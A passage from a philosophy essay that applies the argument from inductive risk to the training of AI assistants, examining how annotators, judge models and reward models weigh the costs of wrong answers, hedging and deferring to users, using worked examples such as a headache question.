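Developers have argued about these costs without using the formula. When Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies and its researchers overruled them, the two groups may have disagreed about how bad an evasive reply is. OpenAI's instructions put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in evaluation, which amounts to setting a lower threshold in training.

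A warning is a milder way of withholding a plain "this is fine". Suppose that a note about raw egg in a mayonnaise recipe saves one reader in 10,000 from an illness. Adding the note is worthwhile if one illness is worse than 10,000 people reading an extra sentence. Many people would add it. But readers who see a warning on every recipe learn to skip them all, so adding a warning does more harm than taking up a few seconds of each reader's time.

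"I don't know" needs a slightly different formula, because it can cost the user something whether or not the unstated answer was right. If silence costs $d$ either way and a wrong answer costs $a$, answering is better when

$$p > 1-\frac{d}{a}$$

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as silence, the threshold for answering is 0.9. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.5. A test that gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" treats them as equally bad, so the threshold is zero and a model gets the best score by always guessing. Whoever wrote the test may have thought it measured only knowledge.

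### The argument premise by premise

The formula tells people how to weigh mistakes if they are going to weigh them, but it doesn't show that they must. Douglas argued for this from moral responsibility, and Havstad (2021), in *Sensational Science, Archaic Hominin Genetics, and Amplified Inductive Risk*, rewrote her reasoning as a deductive argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name a premise to reject. Brown and Stegenga, in *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, then found a gap and closed it. In shortened form, their version has five premises and two conclusions:

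1. **Responsibility.** If scientists have no duty to consider the foreseeable consequences of error, they are not responsible for their actions as scientists.
2. **Link.** If they are not responsible for their actions as scientists, they do not have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
3. **No exemption.** Scientists do have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
4. *First conclusion:* scientists ought to consider the foreseeable consequences of error.
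5. **From consequences to values.** Where they ought to do this, and some of the consequences are non-epistemic, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role inside science.
6. **Cases.** In cases such as the dioxin study, some of the consequences are clearly non-epistemic.
7. *Second conclusion:* in those cases, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role inside science.

Havstad showed that it is false that scientists ought *not* to consider the consequences of error, and she concluded that they ought to consider them. Brown and Stegenga reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. It is false that Nancy ought not to go free-diving in the Maldives, for example, but this means only that she may go, not that she ought to.

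In helpfulness training, a company that tells annotators to ignore the consequences of mistakes is asking for negligent work if annotators ought to consider them, but does nothing wrong if they are merely permitted to.

The **responsibility** premise applies well to people. Douglas bases it on the ordinary ideas of recklessness and negligence, as when a driver ignores the danger to pedestrians. A guideline writer who knows that users will ask about symptoms, but gives no thought to the consequences of a wrong answer, is negligent in the same sense. An annotator who reads the headache question can also foresee both mistakes. The premise doesn't fit a judge model, which few people would hold morally responsible for anything. But the company that selected the model and wrote its prompt can foresee the same mistakes, so the duty falls on it.

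The **link** is close to a matter of definition and holds for annotators as much as for scientists.

**No exemption** is the least secure premise when applied to annotators. Douglas allows that scientists could be excused from considering consequences if the search for truth outranked every other good, or if someone else considered them for the scientists. She rejects the first excuse because society weighs truth against other goods, as when it limits experiments on human subjects or cancels expensive research projects. This excuse is even weaker for a company that aims to make a useful product.

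The second excuse is stronger. According to Havstad, Douglas thinks that scientists can't use it because nobody else knows enough to do the weighing and no institution exists to take it over. Annotators sometimes do have such an institution. A contractor who followed OpenAI's detailed instructions could reasonably leave much of the weighing to the company, which made whoever wrote the instructions responsible for it. Anthropic's early crowdworkers, who interpreted helpfulness as they saw fit, had no comparable excuse. Even an annotator with detailed instructions keeps some responsibility, because she is the one who reads the request and can notice that a life could depend on it.

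People who accept a duty to consider consequences might reject the step **from consequences to values**, hoping to meet that duty without using non-epistemic values. Havstad discusses four ways that scientists could try this, and each has a counterpart in annotation. They could toss a coin, or use only epistemic values such as accuracy. They could refuse to judge uncertain cases, as an annotator does when she marks a tie. Or they could settle small uncertainties and disclose large ones, as an assistant might by giving the user a probability and leaving them to decide. The last resembles Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply to Rudner.

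Havstad answers that none of these is normal scientific practice, so a scientist who adopts one to avoid causing harm is already acting on a non-epistemic value. She adds that nobody could withhold judgment whenever a case is uncertain, because all inductive reasoning is uncertain.

Her first point has less force in helpfulness training. A developer might discard close comparisons only because noisy labels make the reward model less accurate, in which case no moral value would have motivated the rule. But the rule is harder to justify without moral values. If the developer discards the headache comparisons, the model will keep giving A and B about as often as before, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake would be.

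The premise about **cases** has to be checked request by request. A sum and a headache give different results.

Brown and Stegenga both think the repaired argument is sound, but Stegenga defends a version of the value-free ideal that he considers immune to it, while Brown thinks no version is tenable. The argument establishes a role for values in particular cases, and people can accept this while disagreeing about what scientists should aim for.

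### Annotators who follow a rule

An annotator might object that she didn't weigh the cost of being wrong, because she was following instructions to prefer answers that recommend a doctor for any symptom lasting more than two days.

Magnus would accept this description of her. He gives the example of a student who has learned to call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The student may not know that a looser cutoff would produce more false alarms and a stricter one more missed discoveries. A hospital technician may prepare a good blood report without understanding the trade-offs built into the equipment. A philosopher helping biologists count grasshoppers in a rain forest can't estimate how often she overlooks one. None of these people's beliefs reflects their own value judgement.

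The trade-off still exists, because somebody chose 0.05 and that choice made some mistakes more common and others rarer. Magnus concludes that the values behind a belief may belong to an institution or to people who died long ago. Past values can persist in a practice after everyone has forgotten the reasons for it, which Per Wikman-Svahn calls value inertia.

The two-day rule would reflect its author's view of how bad a missed illness is compared with a wasted appointment. The annotator who applies the rule makes no value judgement, but the rule is good only if its author weighed those two mistakes well. Anyone who wants to justify her ranking therefore has to defend the author's judgement, so following the rule does little to make the ranking value-free.

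Helpfulness training may also have value inertia. The judge model's prompt echoes Anthropic's 2021 phrase about "modesty" and "care", and whoever wrote the prompt may have reconsidered the question or just borrowed the wording.

Magnus also describes trade-offs that reflect nobody's values. For example, an engineer with a deadline cuts corners, and the program's users face risks that no one considered. Choosing $\beta$ could be a similar trade-off if the engineer doesn't realise that it affects how often users see the minority's answer. Containment is easier to defend for written rules than for settings like $\beta$, because nobody reviewing a company's value choices would think to check such settings.

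It would be unreasonable to ask annotators to weigh the consequences of being wrong in every comparison. Magnus notes that a person who tried to weigh them for every belief would also have to do so for her beliefs about those consequences, and so on without end. He treats weighing mistakes as a standard that a good practice should meet, and people can often meet it by following a well-made rule.

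The people who write the rules also have their own interests. In Havstad's main example, geneticists extracted DNA from a fingertip bone found in a Siberian cave and identified the Denisovans, an extinct human population. They also found that a few present-day people from Papua and Bougainville had more Denisovan ancestry than people from other regions. Some of the team feared a technical error. In emails that the team's leader, Svante Pääbo, later quoted in a book, they worried that another group would publish first and that they would look like "fools or cowards". Havstad objects that they were thinking about their own reputations, while living Papuans would be harmed if the finding was wrong and racists used it. She calls this amplified inductive risk: scientists are tempted by the rewards of publicity to be reckless just where other people have most to lose.

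A company that writes guidelines for annotators could be similarly tempted to base them on its own costs, even though users have to live with the mistakes. A missed illness might bring a lawsuit, whereas a needless appointment costs the company nothing, so the company may want more caution than its users do. Commercial pressure could also lead it to want less caution, if users prefer an assistant that sounds sure of itself.

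### Error costs in machine learning

Philosophers had applied the argument to machine learning before chat assistants became common, mostly to programs that sort people or images into categories. Johnson imagines a program that detects human shapes. If it switches on the lights in an office, an accuracy of 75% is inconvenient but acceptable. If it keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, it should be nearly perfect. How accurate the program needs to be depends on its use, even if the data and the code are identical.

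Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, makes a related argument about programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend. He argues that their designers have to make trade-offs that reflect values, so the programs are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions.

Johnson illustrates such a trade-off with COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a risk score for each defendant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of these scores and found that the program falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Researchers then proved that a program generally can't meet three plausible standards of fairness at once: equally accurate scores for both groups, equal rates of false alarms, and equal rates of missed reoffenders.

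Critics of COMPAS gave most weight to false alarms. Johnson reads their objection as the argument from inductive risk, because they held that a false alarm harms black defendants so much that courts should demand more certainty. Defenders of COMPAS also appealed to risk, warning that judges might be more biased without the program. Like the two annotators, both sides could accept the same figures and still disagree about which mistakes mattered most.

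Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, finds the value judgement earlier, in the training itself. A program learns to classify patients by whether they have cancer by reducing the total penalty for its mistakes, so someone has to set the penalties for missing a cancer and for raising a false alarm. The patient data can't determine these penalties, because they depend on how much people mind each mistake. Karaca therefore distinguishes the risk modellers build into a program from the risk users take when they decide to rely on it. Different people make these two decisions and may have different values.

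Sterkenburg is more cautious. Data never determine a single model, and he thinks some philosophers conclude too quickly from this that the choice of model must rest on values, since there can be good epistemic reasons for preferring one learning method to another. But he agrees that non-epistemic judgements inevitably come in when people turn these methods into working systems.

A reward model fits Karaca's account closely, because predicting which of two answers won a comparison is a classification with two classes. The standard formula penalizes equally confident wrong predictions the same amount, whether the comparison is about chest pain or the title of a poem. A developer could give medical comparisons ten times the weight, but would then have to justify that number. Keeping every weight at one also implies a view about how much the mistakes matter.

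The modellers Karaca describes know what their program is for. A hospital that commissions a cancer classifier can ask its doctors and patients how they weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. But the developer of an assistant trains one model for students, novelists and people with headaches, so no single intended use determines how bad each mistake would be.

### Where the argument has little force

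Douglas never claimed that inductive risk matters everywhere. She distinguished four situations, which translate fairly easily into requests to an assistant.

| Situation | Example of a request | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance of error | What is 17 × 24? | No |
| Errors have no practical consequences outside the subject | Who is the innkeeper in this novel? | Hardly |
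| Errors may matter, but nobody can foresee how | How does a pressure valve work? | Depends on the case |
| Foreseeable practical harm | Should I see a doctor about this headache? | Yes |

Developers may have less excuse than scientists in the third situation. Someone who answers one question about pressure valves can't know how the answer will be used, but a developer whose assistant answers thousands of them can expect that some of the people asking are about to repair a boiler.

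In the second situation, there is still a threshold even though mistakes do little harm, because it depends on how bad the possible mistakes are relative to each other. Two annotators could therefore have thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 for naming the innkeeper and rank the answers differently. But the annotator whose threshold is rejected loses almost nothing, and none of an assistant's users would have much reason to complain about whose threshold the company adopted.

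The argument also doesn't apply when the answers don't differ over an uncertain claim. People may disagree about which of two accurate summaries of the abortion dispute is fairer, but neither summary is more likely to be false, so if values affect that choice, they do so for some other reason.

A judgement about how bad a mistake would be can be a value judgement without being contested. If a user reports crushing chest pain, nearly everyone would want the assistant to tell the user to call an ambulance, including people who weigh the possible mistakes differently. One person may think a missed heart attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless ambulance and another may say 50 times, but the chance of a heart attack is high enough that both reach the same answer.

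Inductive risk is therefore a bigger problem for value-freedom than for agreement, which allows values that nearly everyone shares. Whenever a foreseeable harm helps decide which answer is better, as with the headache, the chest pain and the security hole in the online shop, the choice is not value-free. Informed people can still agree on the answer unless the probability falls between the lowest and highest thresholds they hold. The headache falls in that range if real people's ratios resemble the invented ones of 19 and 99, though a good follow-up question might move the probability out of it.

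Whether the nine-year-old should walk to school alone is harder to settle. Parents weigh safety against independence so differently that their thresholds for acceptable risk are probably too far apart for a follow-up question to help.

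## Whether the value judgement can be left to the user

Unlike the annotators, the user with the headache knows how much worse a missed illness would be for them than a wasted appointment. If the assistant supplied the facts and the user weighed the two mistakes, annotators might never have to weigh them. Defenders of the value-free ideal have proposed a similar division of labour between scientists and the people who act on their results.

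### Giving the user a probability

Rudner had argued that scientists have to make value judgements because they accept and reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that these decisions require value judgements, but argued that making them can't be the scientist's job, because no single threshold for acceptance suits every use of a hypothesis.

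Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable that the batch contains no live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys, and the probability may be high enough for monkeys but too low for children. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will then give one of them the wrong advice. The strictest standard that anyone needs would be wrong for everybody with less at stake. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give both people the probability and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each of them.

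The headache answer might give a probability, using the invented figure from earlier: "About 2 in 100 people with a headache like yours have a condition that needs treatment." A cautious user, who thinks a missed illness is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, will see a doctor, while a relaxed user, who thinks it is 19 times as bad, will stay at home.

Both users do better than they would by following advice meant for the other. If one needless visit counts as a loss of 1, the cautious user's expected loss is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 from staying at home and 0.98 from going. The relaxed user's is 0.38 from staying at home and 0.98 from going. Following answer A therefore increases the cautious user's expected loss by 1.00, and following answer B increases the relaxed user's by 0.60.

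Rudner anticipated the proposal and replied that a scientist who settles on a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, which may also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. Douglas thinks this leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks it probably doesn't, since in practice scientists rarely go on to the higher levels.

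The threshold formula gives Henschen some support. Suppose the risk seems equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 3 in 100. Expected loss rises in proportion to the risk, so for a single decision this is the same as a risk of 2 in 100. The user needs only the average risk and can ignore how likely each estimate is.

But someone still has to produce the average. Brown points out in *For Values in Science* that different models and methods give different probabilities, a problem Henschen doesn't deal with. Suppose the risk is 1.5 in 100 for people under fifty and 3 in 100 for older people. A sixty-year-old whose ratio is 40 should stay at home according to the general figure of 2 in 100, but see a doctor according to the figure for their own age. The figure also depends on what counts as "a condition that needs treatment". It will be much higher if migraine counts, and whether migraine counts depends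 partly on how much suffering seems worth a doctor's time.

An assistant could give a range, which would let many users decide without anyone having to choose a single figure. Henschen similarly suggests that a pathologist could count every unclear dioxin slide as healthy, then as cancerous, and report both totals. If the headache answer gives a risk of 1.5 to 3 in 100, the cautious user should still see a doctor and the relaxed user should still stay at home. Only users with ratios between about 32 and 66 would be left unsure.

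Leaving the value judgement to the user doesn't remove every choice made along the way. Henschen holds that the risks taken at each step add up to the total risk of the final hypothesis, so dealing with the total is enough. Brown replies that the consequences of mistakes can't be added up the way uncertainties can, because they may be of quite different kinds. For example, leaving migraine out of the count harms people with migraine, and widening the range for serious illness doesn't help them.

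Jeffrey may not have meant to rescue the value-free ideal. Sterkenburg reports that Harvard and Winsberg read him as arguing only that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey wrote that "we seem to have been driven" to the view that scientists should supply probabilities, and then listed "great difficulties" with it. The view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, where electrodynamics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

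Sterkenburg adds that having a probability is different from providing one. An assistant is always providing one. Annotators will compare "about 2 in 100" with other candidate answers, such as "probably nothing" and "see a doctor", and they may prefer it or find it cold. The number still improves the answer about the headache, because two people with different values can both use it. A number helps much less when nobody has a trustworthy figure or when users don't know what to do with one.

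### Believing something and advising someone

Unlike Jeffrey, Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but he also thought that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. In his view, only deciding how to act needs a value judgement, and a scientist as such only has to decide what to believe. Levi's *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* examines the opposing view, that accepting a claim just means acting on it in pursuit of some objective.

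Everyday examples seem to support Levi. People who insure their houses against fire don't believe their houses will burn down. Likewise, the cautious and the relaxed annotator could both believe the headache is harmless, even though only the relaxed one would stay at home with it.

Stating a belief in reply to a practical question is a way of giving advice. Suppose a user asks whether to see a doctor about a headache, and an assistant that states only its beliefs answers, "This is an ordinary tension headache." The user will almost certainly take this as a "no", even though the answer doesn't mention doctors.

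Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, makes a distinction similar to Levi's. Norton holds that scientists make ethical judgements as members of society and that Rudner wrongly counted these as part of science. On this view, merely accepting that a procedure yields an uncontaminated drug does not affect anyone's health. The consequences begin when the scientist recommends the procedure in a manual or advises the people in charge.

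An assistant's answers are much more like the manual than like a scientist's private belief. So even if Norton and Levi are right about science, annotators would still have to consider what happens to users who rely on the answers.

Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, defend the ideal in another way. They argue that it serves the goal of objectivity, so a conflict with practical or ethical goals can't refute it, just as the ideal of a just society isn't refuted if justice weakens the economy. They accept that people have to choose between conflicting ideals according to their most basic goals. A company that trains an assistant to be useful has already put a practical goal first.

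Even decisions about what to believe may not be purely epistemic. Henschen thinks they can depend on pragmatic considerations, meaning technical goals, which he distinguishes from value judgements. Brown objects that pragmatic considerations are a kind of value judgement. This objection matters to whether such decisions are value-free, since value-freedom rules out practical values too, but it has little bearing on whether people can agree on them. For example, an annotator who prefers an answer short enough to read on a phone has a practical goal that few people would dispute.

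Levi's distinction is still useful for writing answers, because an assistant can put what is probably true in one sentence and what to do about it in another. This makes containment a little easier, since anyone checking the answer can see which sentence depends on how bad each mistake would be and can replace the advice without changing the facts.

### Hedging until nobody could object

Gregor Betz has defended the value-free ideal by arguing that scientists can qualify their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. In terms of the formula, hedging raises a statement's probability until it passes everyone's threshold, so people who disagree about how bad an error would be can all accept it.

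A hedged headache answer might be, "Most headaches like yours pass without treatment, but a few have a serious cause." This is true beyond reasonable doubt, so neither annotator could call it inaccurate. Hedging works well when the weaker claim is still useful. For example, someone who asks how long a drive takes can plan with "four to five hours".

The user with the headache probably already knew that most headaches pass and a few don't. Brown describes the problem as a trade-off between certainty and informativeness. Scientists can always be more certain by saying less, and how much they should say depends on what their audience needs. Brown cites Frisch, who draws on Elliott's principle against "passing the buck". Scientists can do harm by committing only to a heavily hedged claim when their judgement on the plain claim would help someone decide.

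A hedged answer also has consequences, because users still do something after reading it. If 80 of every 100 users respond by staying at home, the answer has much the same effect on those 80 as answer A. An annotator who prefers the hedged answer hasn't avoided the choice between A and B, because she has left it to whatever users would have done anyway.

Better calibration doesn't settle how much an answer should be hedged. Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match what happens, so that about 2 in 100 of the people told "2 in 100" turn out to be ill. Researchers can check this without moral judgement. But an assistant that tells everyone "2 in 100" and one that asks about symptoms, then tells half of its users "1 in 100" and the other half "3 in 100", can both be perfectly calibrated. The second is more informative, but it takes more of the user's time and asks for private medical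 details. Measuring calibration can't determine whether the extra information is worth the time and loss of privacy.

In preference tuning, annotators' choices determine how much the trained model hedges. If seven of ten annotators prefer a plain answer to a hedged one, the model may hardly ever hedge. This can happen even when a company's guidelines ask for careful hedging, if its annotators find hedges irritating. A judge model whose prompt stresses caution could instead make the trained model hedge more. In both cases, the level of hedging comes from particular people's tastes and worries, without anyone having to decide that it was the right level.

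Betz's proposal therefore works for claims that remain useful after hedging. It fails in the headache example because the claims everyone can accept leave out most of what the user wanted to know.

### One standard for everyone

Scientists could also hold every public statement to the same standard instead of adjusting their claims to each audience. The philosopher Stephen John has defended a fixed, demanding standard for public communication because the public includes people with very different values. Readers who know the standard can make their own allowances. For example, a cautious reader who knows that a source uses the word "safe" only when the probability of safety is above 0.95 can look for further evidence.

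Trust is another reason for keeping to one standard. W. E. B. Du Bois argued, on Bright's interpretation (discussed by Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht), that a democratic public will rely on scientists only if the scientists seek nothing but the truth. Du Bois objected to scientists letting politics shape their reports even when he shared their goals. The same worry applies to an assistant used by a Catholic, a libertarian and a socialist. They may trust a company more if it applies one rule to all its assistant's answers than if it decides case by case how sure to be.

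If the company's standard is 0.95, the assistant may tell the headache user, "You don't need treatment," since the probability of that is 0.98. If the standard is 0.99, it has to say something like, "The evidence doesn't rule out a condition that needs treatment." The relaxed annotator prefers the first answer and the cautious annotator prefers the second, so a fixed standard moves their disagreement to the choice of the number. Jeffrey's objection to a single strict threshold also applies here.

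One could instead let dangerous consequences raise the usual standard of evidence but never lower it. Rudner's example of the first atomic bomb makes this attractive. In Norton's account, Rudner wondered how sure the physicists had to be that the explosion wouldn't start a chain reaction that destroyed the planet. Nobody would complain that they demanded too much evidence. The higher standard works here because the physicists could wait, and waiting was much safer than being wrong.

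A user who is deciding what to do tonight can't wait for more evidence. Demanding more evidence before saying "you don't need a doctor" means demanding less before saying "you may need one". A rule to only ever raise the standard of evidence therefore gives no guidance until somebody has decided whether it is worse to send a user to a doctor unnecessarily or to reassure one who needs care.

A fixed standard is most convincing for settled knowledge. Brown describes Hugh Lacey's view that scientists hold a claim as textbook knowledge only after removing all legitimate doubt over the very long run. An assistant can repeat such claims about the boiling point of water or the structure of DNA, and nobody's threshold for accepting them will matter. Brown objects that most science useful to society has to deliver results much sooner. Most requests for advice also need an answer sooner than that.

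Even so, the company could publish its standard, and outsiders could then argue about it or replace it. Fixing a standard does more to contain the value judgement than to get people to agree on it.

### Asking what matters to the user

Jeffrey's other option was to make a separate decision for each case. A scientist could not do this when publishing a result that thousands of strangers might use, but an assistant answers one person at a time and can first ask what that person prefers. It might write, "Would you rather risk a wasted appointment or a small chance of leaving something untreated?" If the user is more worried about missing an illness, the assistant recommends seeing a doctor. Otherwise, it recommends waiting and lists the warning signs.

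Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht report John's moral reason for this approach. John distinguishes wishful thinking from wishful speaking, which is asserting a claim because of the good it will do. Wishful speaking treats listeners as a means to the speaker's ends, even if those ends are noble. But it may be entirely proper to tell a policy-maker something that depends on a value judgement if the policy-maker endorses that judgement. John therefore proposes a "value-apt ideal", under which scientists must not rely on values incompatible with those of their audience.

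This changes the annotator's task considerably, because the user's ratio is a fact about the user, like their age. An annotator who thinks waiting is foolish can still see that it suits a user who has asked for as few appointments as possible.

The assistant can also give a conditional answer without asking the question: "If a 2 in 100 chance of leaving something untreated would worry you more than a wasted appointment, see a doctor. Otherwise you can reasonably wait, as long as you have none of these signs." Henschen, following an argument by Schurz, similarly recommends that scientists accept hypotheses only hypothetically, if at all, giving the probability and the benefits and drawbacks of relying on the hypothesis for a particular purpose. Brown denies that this makes the result value-free, since the scientist still chooses how much information to give up for certainty, but he allows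 that it may be a good way of managing values, which may be enough for an assistant.

Asking is worthwhile if users differ a lot. Suppose half of them are cautious, with a ratio of 99, and half are relaxed, with a ratio of 19. The average expected loss, measured in needless visits, is 1.18 if everyone gets answer A and 0.98 if everyone gets B. It falls to 0.68 if the assistant asks first and gives each user the answer that suits them. The question is therefore worth asking if it bothers users less than 0.30 of a needless visit would, which is surely the case. If only one user in a hundred is cautious, the gain over giving everyone A shrinks to 0.01, and an assistant that asks everyone such questions soon becomes a nuisance.

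Many users also won't know their own ratio. Their answer may depend on whether the assistant says "98 in 100 have nothing seriously wrong" or "2 in 100 have something that needs treatment". Asking can also delay urgent advice. A user with crushing chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance" before anything else.

An assistant could try to infer what the user wants from the way they write. Someone who says that they have "wasted enough time on doctors" is probably relaxed about headaches. But this inference can also be wrong, and its threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Giving A to a cautious user costs an extra 1.00, while giving B to a relaxed user costs an extra 0.60. The assistant should therefore treat a user as relaxed only if the probability that they are exceeds

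$$\frac{1.00}{1.00+0.60}=0.625$$

Following the user's intention therefore brings back inductive risk, here the risk of being wrong about the user. The problem is smaller than before, because the formula now weights errors by users' own priorities instead of the annotator's. But the formula assumes that a needless visit is equally bad for everyone, when it may be much worse for a worker who loses a day's pay than for a pensioner who lives next to the surgery.

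Knowing exactly what users want wouldn't settle every value question, because what they want may not be in their interest. Gabriel accounts for this possibility in his list of targets. An annotator who defers to a user's stated wish has taken a position on when people should be free to make their own mistakes.

### Facts that come first and choices nobody states

Users can weigh only the considerations that an answer gives them. A parent who asks whether a nine-year-old may walk to school alone could get an answer that leaves the decision to them: "Many children of this age can manage a short, familiar route after practice. The main danger is crossing roads. You know your child and the route, so this is your decision." Another answer could give the same facts and also defer to the parent, but start with the danger and mention the practice at the end. The two answers might well lead to different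 decisions.

A developer could ask parents which facts they want first, but an answer that involves ten choices between two options has 1,024 possible versions. Brown similarly argues that the intermediate decisions in research are too many and too complex for scientists to hand them all to policy-makers.

Most users will also state no preference, so the assistant needs a default. Suppose that six in ten users are relaxed and four in ten are cautious, with the same ratios as before. The majority prefers A, but B does less total harm because the average ratio is 51, just above the 49 at which the two answers are equally harmful. Preference tuning would normally favour A if the annotators voted like these users, because it counts votes. Whether to follow the majority or minimise total harm is itself contested, and either choice could be defended with good reasons.

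A company might prefer to set its default by what statisticians call the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. For the headache, anyone who thinks a missed illness is worse than a needless visit would then choose B and send the user to the doctor, even if the risk of illness were one in a million. Jeffrey calls minimax an "unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general rule, although he accepts that some situations call for it. He thought we lacked an account of which situations those are, and a developer choosing a default needs one.

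Warning users about the default helps somewhat. An assistant can say, "I lean towards caution on medical questions, so tell me if you'd rather I didn't." Users who read this can correct for it. But people often keep whatever setting they start with, so the company's choice will still determine many of the answers.

### When someone else bears the cost

Leaving the decision to the user works best when the user also bears the consequences. A user who asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas may not care about safety, but the gas could harm a flatmate who never agreed to the risk. The user's own weighting of helpfulness against safety can't justify an answer that endangers the flatmate. An annotator has to weigh the flatmate's safety against how useful the information is to everyone else who asks.

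Even in the headache example, a user's choice affects other people. If a hundred users see a doctor and 98 of them are healthy, those 98 visits, at ten minutes each, take more than 16 hours of doctors' time. A user with good insurance may regard a needless visit as free, but it delays patients further down the waiting list. Telling users about the waiting list might make the health system fairer, or it might discourage someone who is seriously ill. Asking users what they want can't settle whether an assistant should mention it, because the disagreement is between users and other patients.

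In the example of the walk to school, the parent makes the decision but the child takes the risk. Most people accept that parents may make ordinary decisions for their children within the law, so an assistant can defer to a parent about a quiet route without taking much of a side. The more dangerous the road, the fewer people will accept that the decision is the parent's alone. At some point the assistant has to warn the parent firmly or advise against the walk, and people disagree about where that point is.

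Deferring to users does not make training value-free, because respect for their decisions is a moral value, but it is a value that most people share. Informed people may never agree on how many needless doctor's visits are justified to avoid missing one illness, but nearly all would let a competent adult decide how much risk to take with their own headache. When the consequences fall mostly on users and they say what they want, annotators can therefore rank many answers using only that shared value and the facts. The remaining contested choices are mostly about defaults, which facts to include and in what order, and harm to others. A company can publish its defaults and its limits on harm for outsiders to inspect, but annotators judge the selection and order of facts anew in almost every comparison.

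## Whether accuracy, relevance and clarity are value-free standards

A company could try to keep disputed values out of these small choices by telling annotators to judge only whether an answer is accurate, relevant, complete and clear. These standards sound neutral, and they resemble the ones scientists use to compare theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The value-free ideal lets scientists use all five because they count as epistemic values. If the annotators' standards are also epistemic, helpfulness training might meet this ideal for many requests, at least where mistakes do little harm.

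### Longino's argument against a clean line

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in 1996 that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from other values. She compared Kuhn's list of standards with one drawn from feminist work on science, which includes novelty and a readiness to recognise many different kinds of things. Johnson finds two arguments in this comparison.

The justification argument concerns people's reasons for choosing one standard over another. Kuhn's standard of consistency favours new theories that fit the accepted ones, while novelty favours theories that depart from them. A scientist who thinks the accepted theories have kept women invisible has a political reason to prefer novelty. Longino adds that people who are content with the status quo will prefer consistency. If political reasons decide between the two standards, neither is purely epistemic. The same problem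 would arise if a company's guidelines told annotators to mark down answers that contradict leading medical bodies. The company could argue that these bodies are usually right, but a critic who thinks they have neglected some patients would want a different rule.

The constitutive argument is about what a standard amounts to once people apply it in a particular society. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping drug that American regulators approved in 1992. The trials took no account of average differences in metabolism between men and women, so both got the same recommended dose. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. In Johnson's account, the original researchers preferred a simple picture with one kind of patient. Because their society treats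 men as the standard case, that patient was male, and so the preference for simplicity brought in a social value, whether or not anyone intended it.

A defender of value-freedom can reply that the dose was wrong for women, and that accuracy is enough to condemn it. That seems right about this dose, but patients also differ in age, weight and liver function, and no trial can test every combination. Someone has to decide which groups to check for dosing errors and how much to spend on finding an error that affects only a small group, and accuracy alone can't settle either question.

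### Epistemic reasons for learning methods

Johnson extends both arguments to machine learning. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so programmers have to add assumptions before a program can learn anything. Johnson argues that anyone who tries to justify those assumptions will probably end up appealing to social or political aims.

Sterkenburg thinks that when the epistemic reasons for an assumption run out, it doesn't follow that a moral reason takes over. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can't prove that the future will resemble the past. If moral values could justify such assumptions, they would solve Hume's problem, but caring about fairness doesn't give anyone a reason to expect the sun to rise.

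Many assumptions also have ordinary factual support. A chemist who finds that a few samples of a salt form crystals of the same shape may conclude that all samples do, assuming that each crystalline substance has a characteristic shape. That assumption is true or false regardless of the chemist's politics.

Some learning methods also have mathematical support. A common one picks, from a limited set of candidate rules, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. A theorem shows that if the set isn't too complex and there are enough examples, the chosen rule will very probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the set. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, a standard version of the theorem gives 95% confidence that the chosen rule's accuracy is within five percentage points of the best candidate's. The proof has no moral premise, but it assumes that the examples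 are independent draws from the same source as later cases. Sterkenburg remarks that theorists assume this partly because it makes the mathematics easier.

Convenience matters more once people build something. Sterkenburg's main example is a program from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits from American mail. Its designers used facts about images, such as that a detector for some feature is likely to be useful in more than one part of the picture. But they couldn't train the program directly to misread as few digits as possible, because their method needed a measure of error that changes smoothly. They chose squared error, although knowledge of digits didn't require it. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a phrase from the philosopher Wendy Parker. He counts them as non-epistemic, but leaves open whether mere convenience belongs with moral and social values.

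The designers' use of squared error does little to weaken the separation claim. Value-freedom is about identifying good answers, and a postal clerk needs no practical value to see that the program has read a 7 as a 1. Hardly anyone would object to squared error on moral grounds either. Longino's argument therefore doesn't show that accuracy is really a political value. The more serious difficulty is that applying epistemic standards to a real answer requires further choices that the standards don't settle.

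### One answer under four standards

Suppose a user asks how long after taking a certain sleeping pill they can drive. To use invented figures, six in ten people are fit to drive after 7 hours, and the other four, mostly women, need 12. An assistant replies: "Most people can drive 7 hours after taking it. Some people, especially women, need 12 hours. Alcohol makes the effect last longer."

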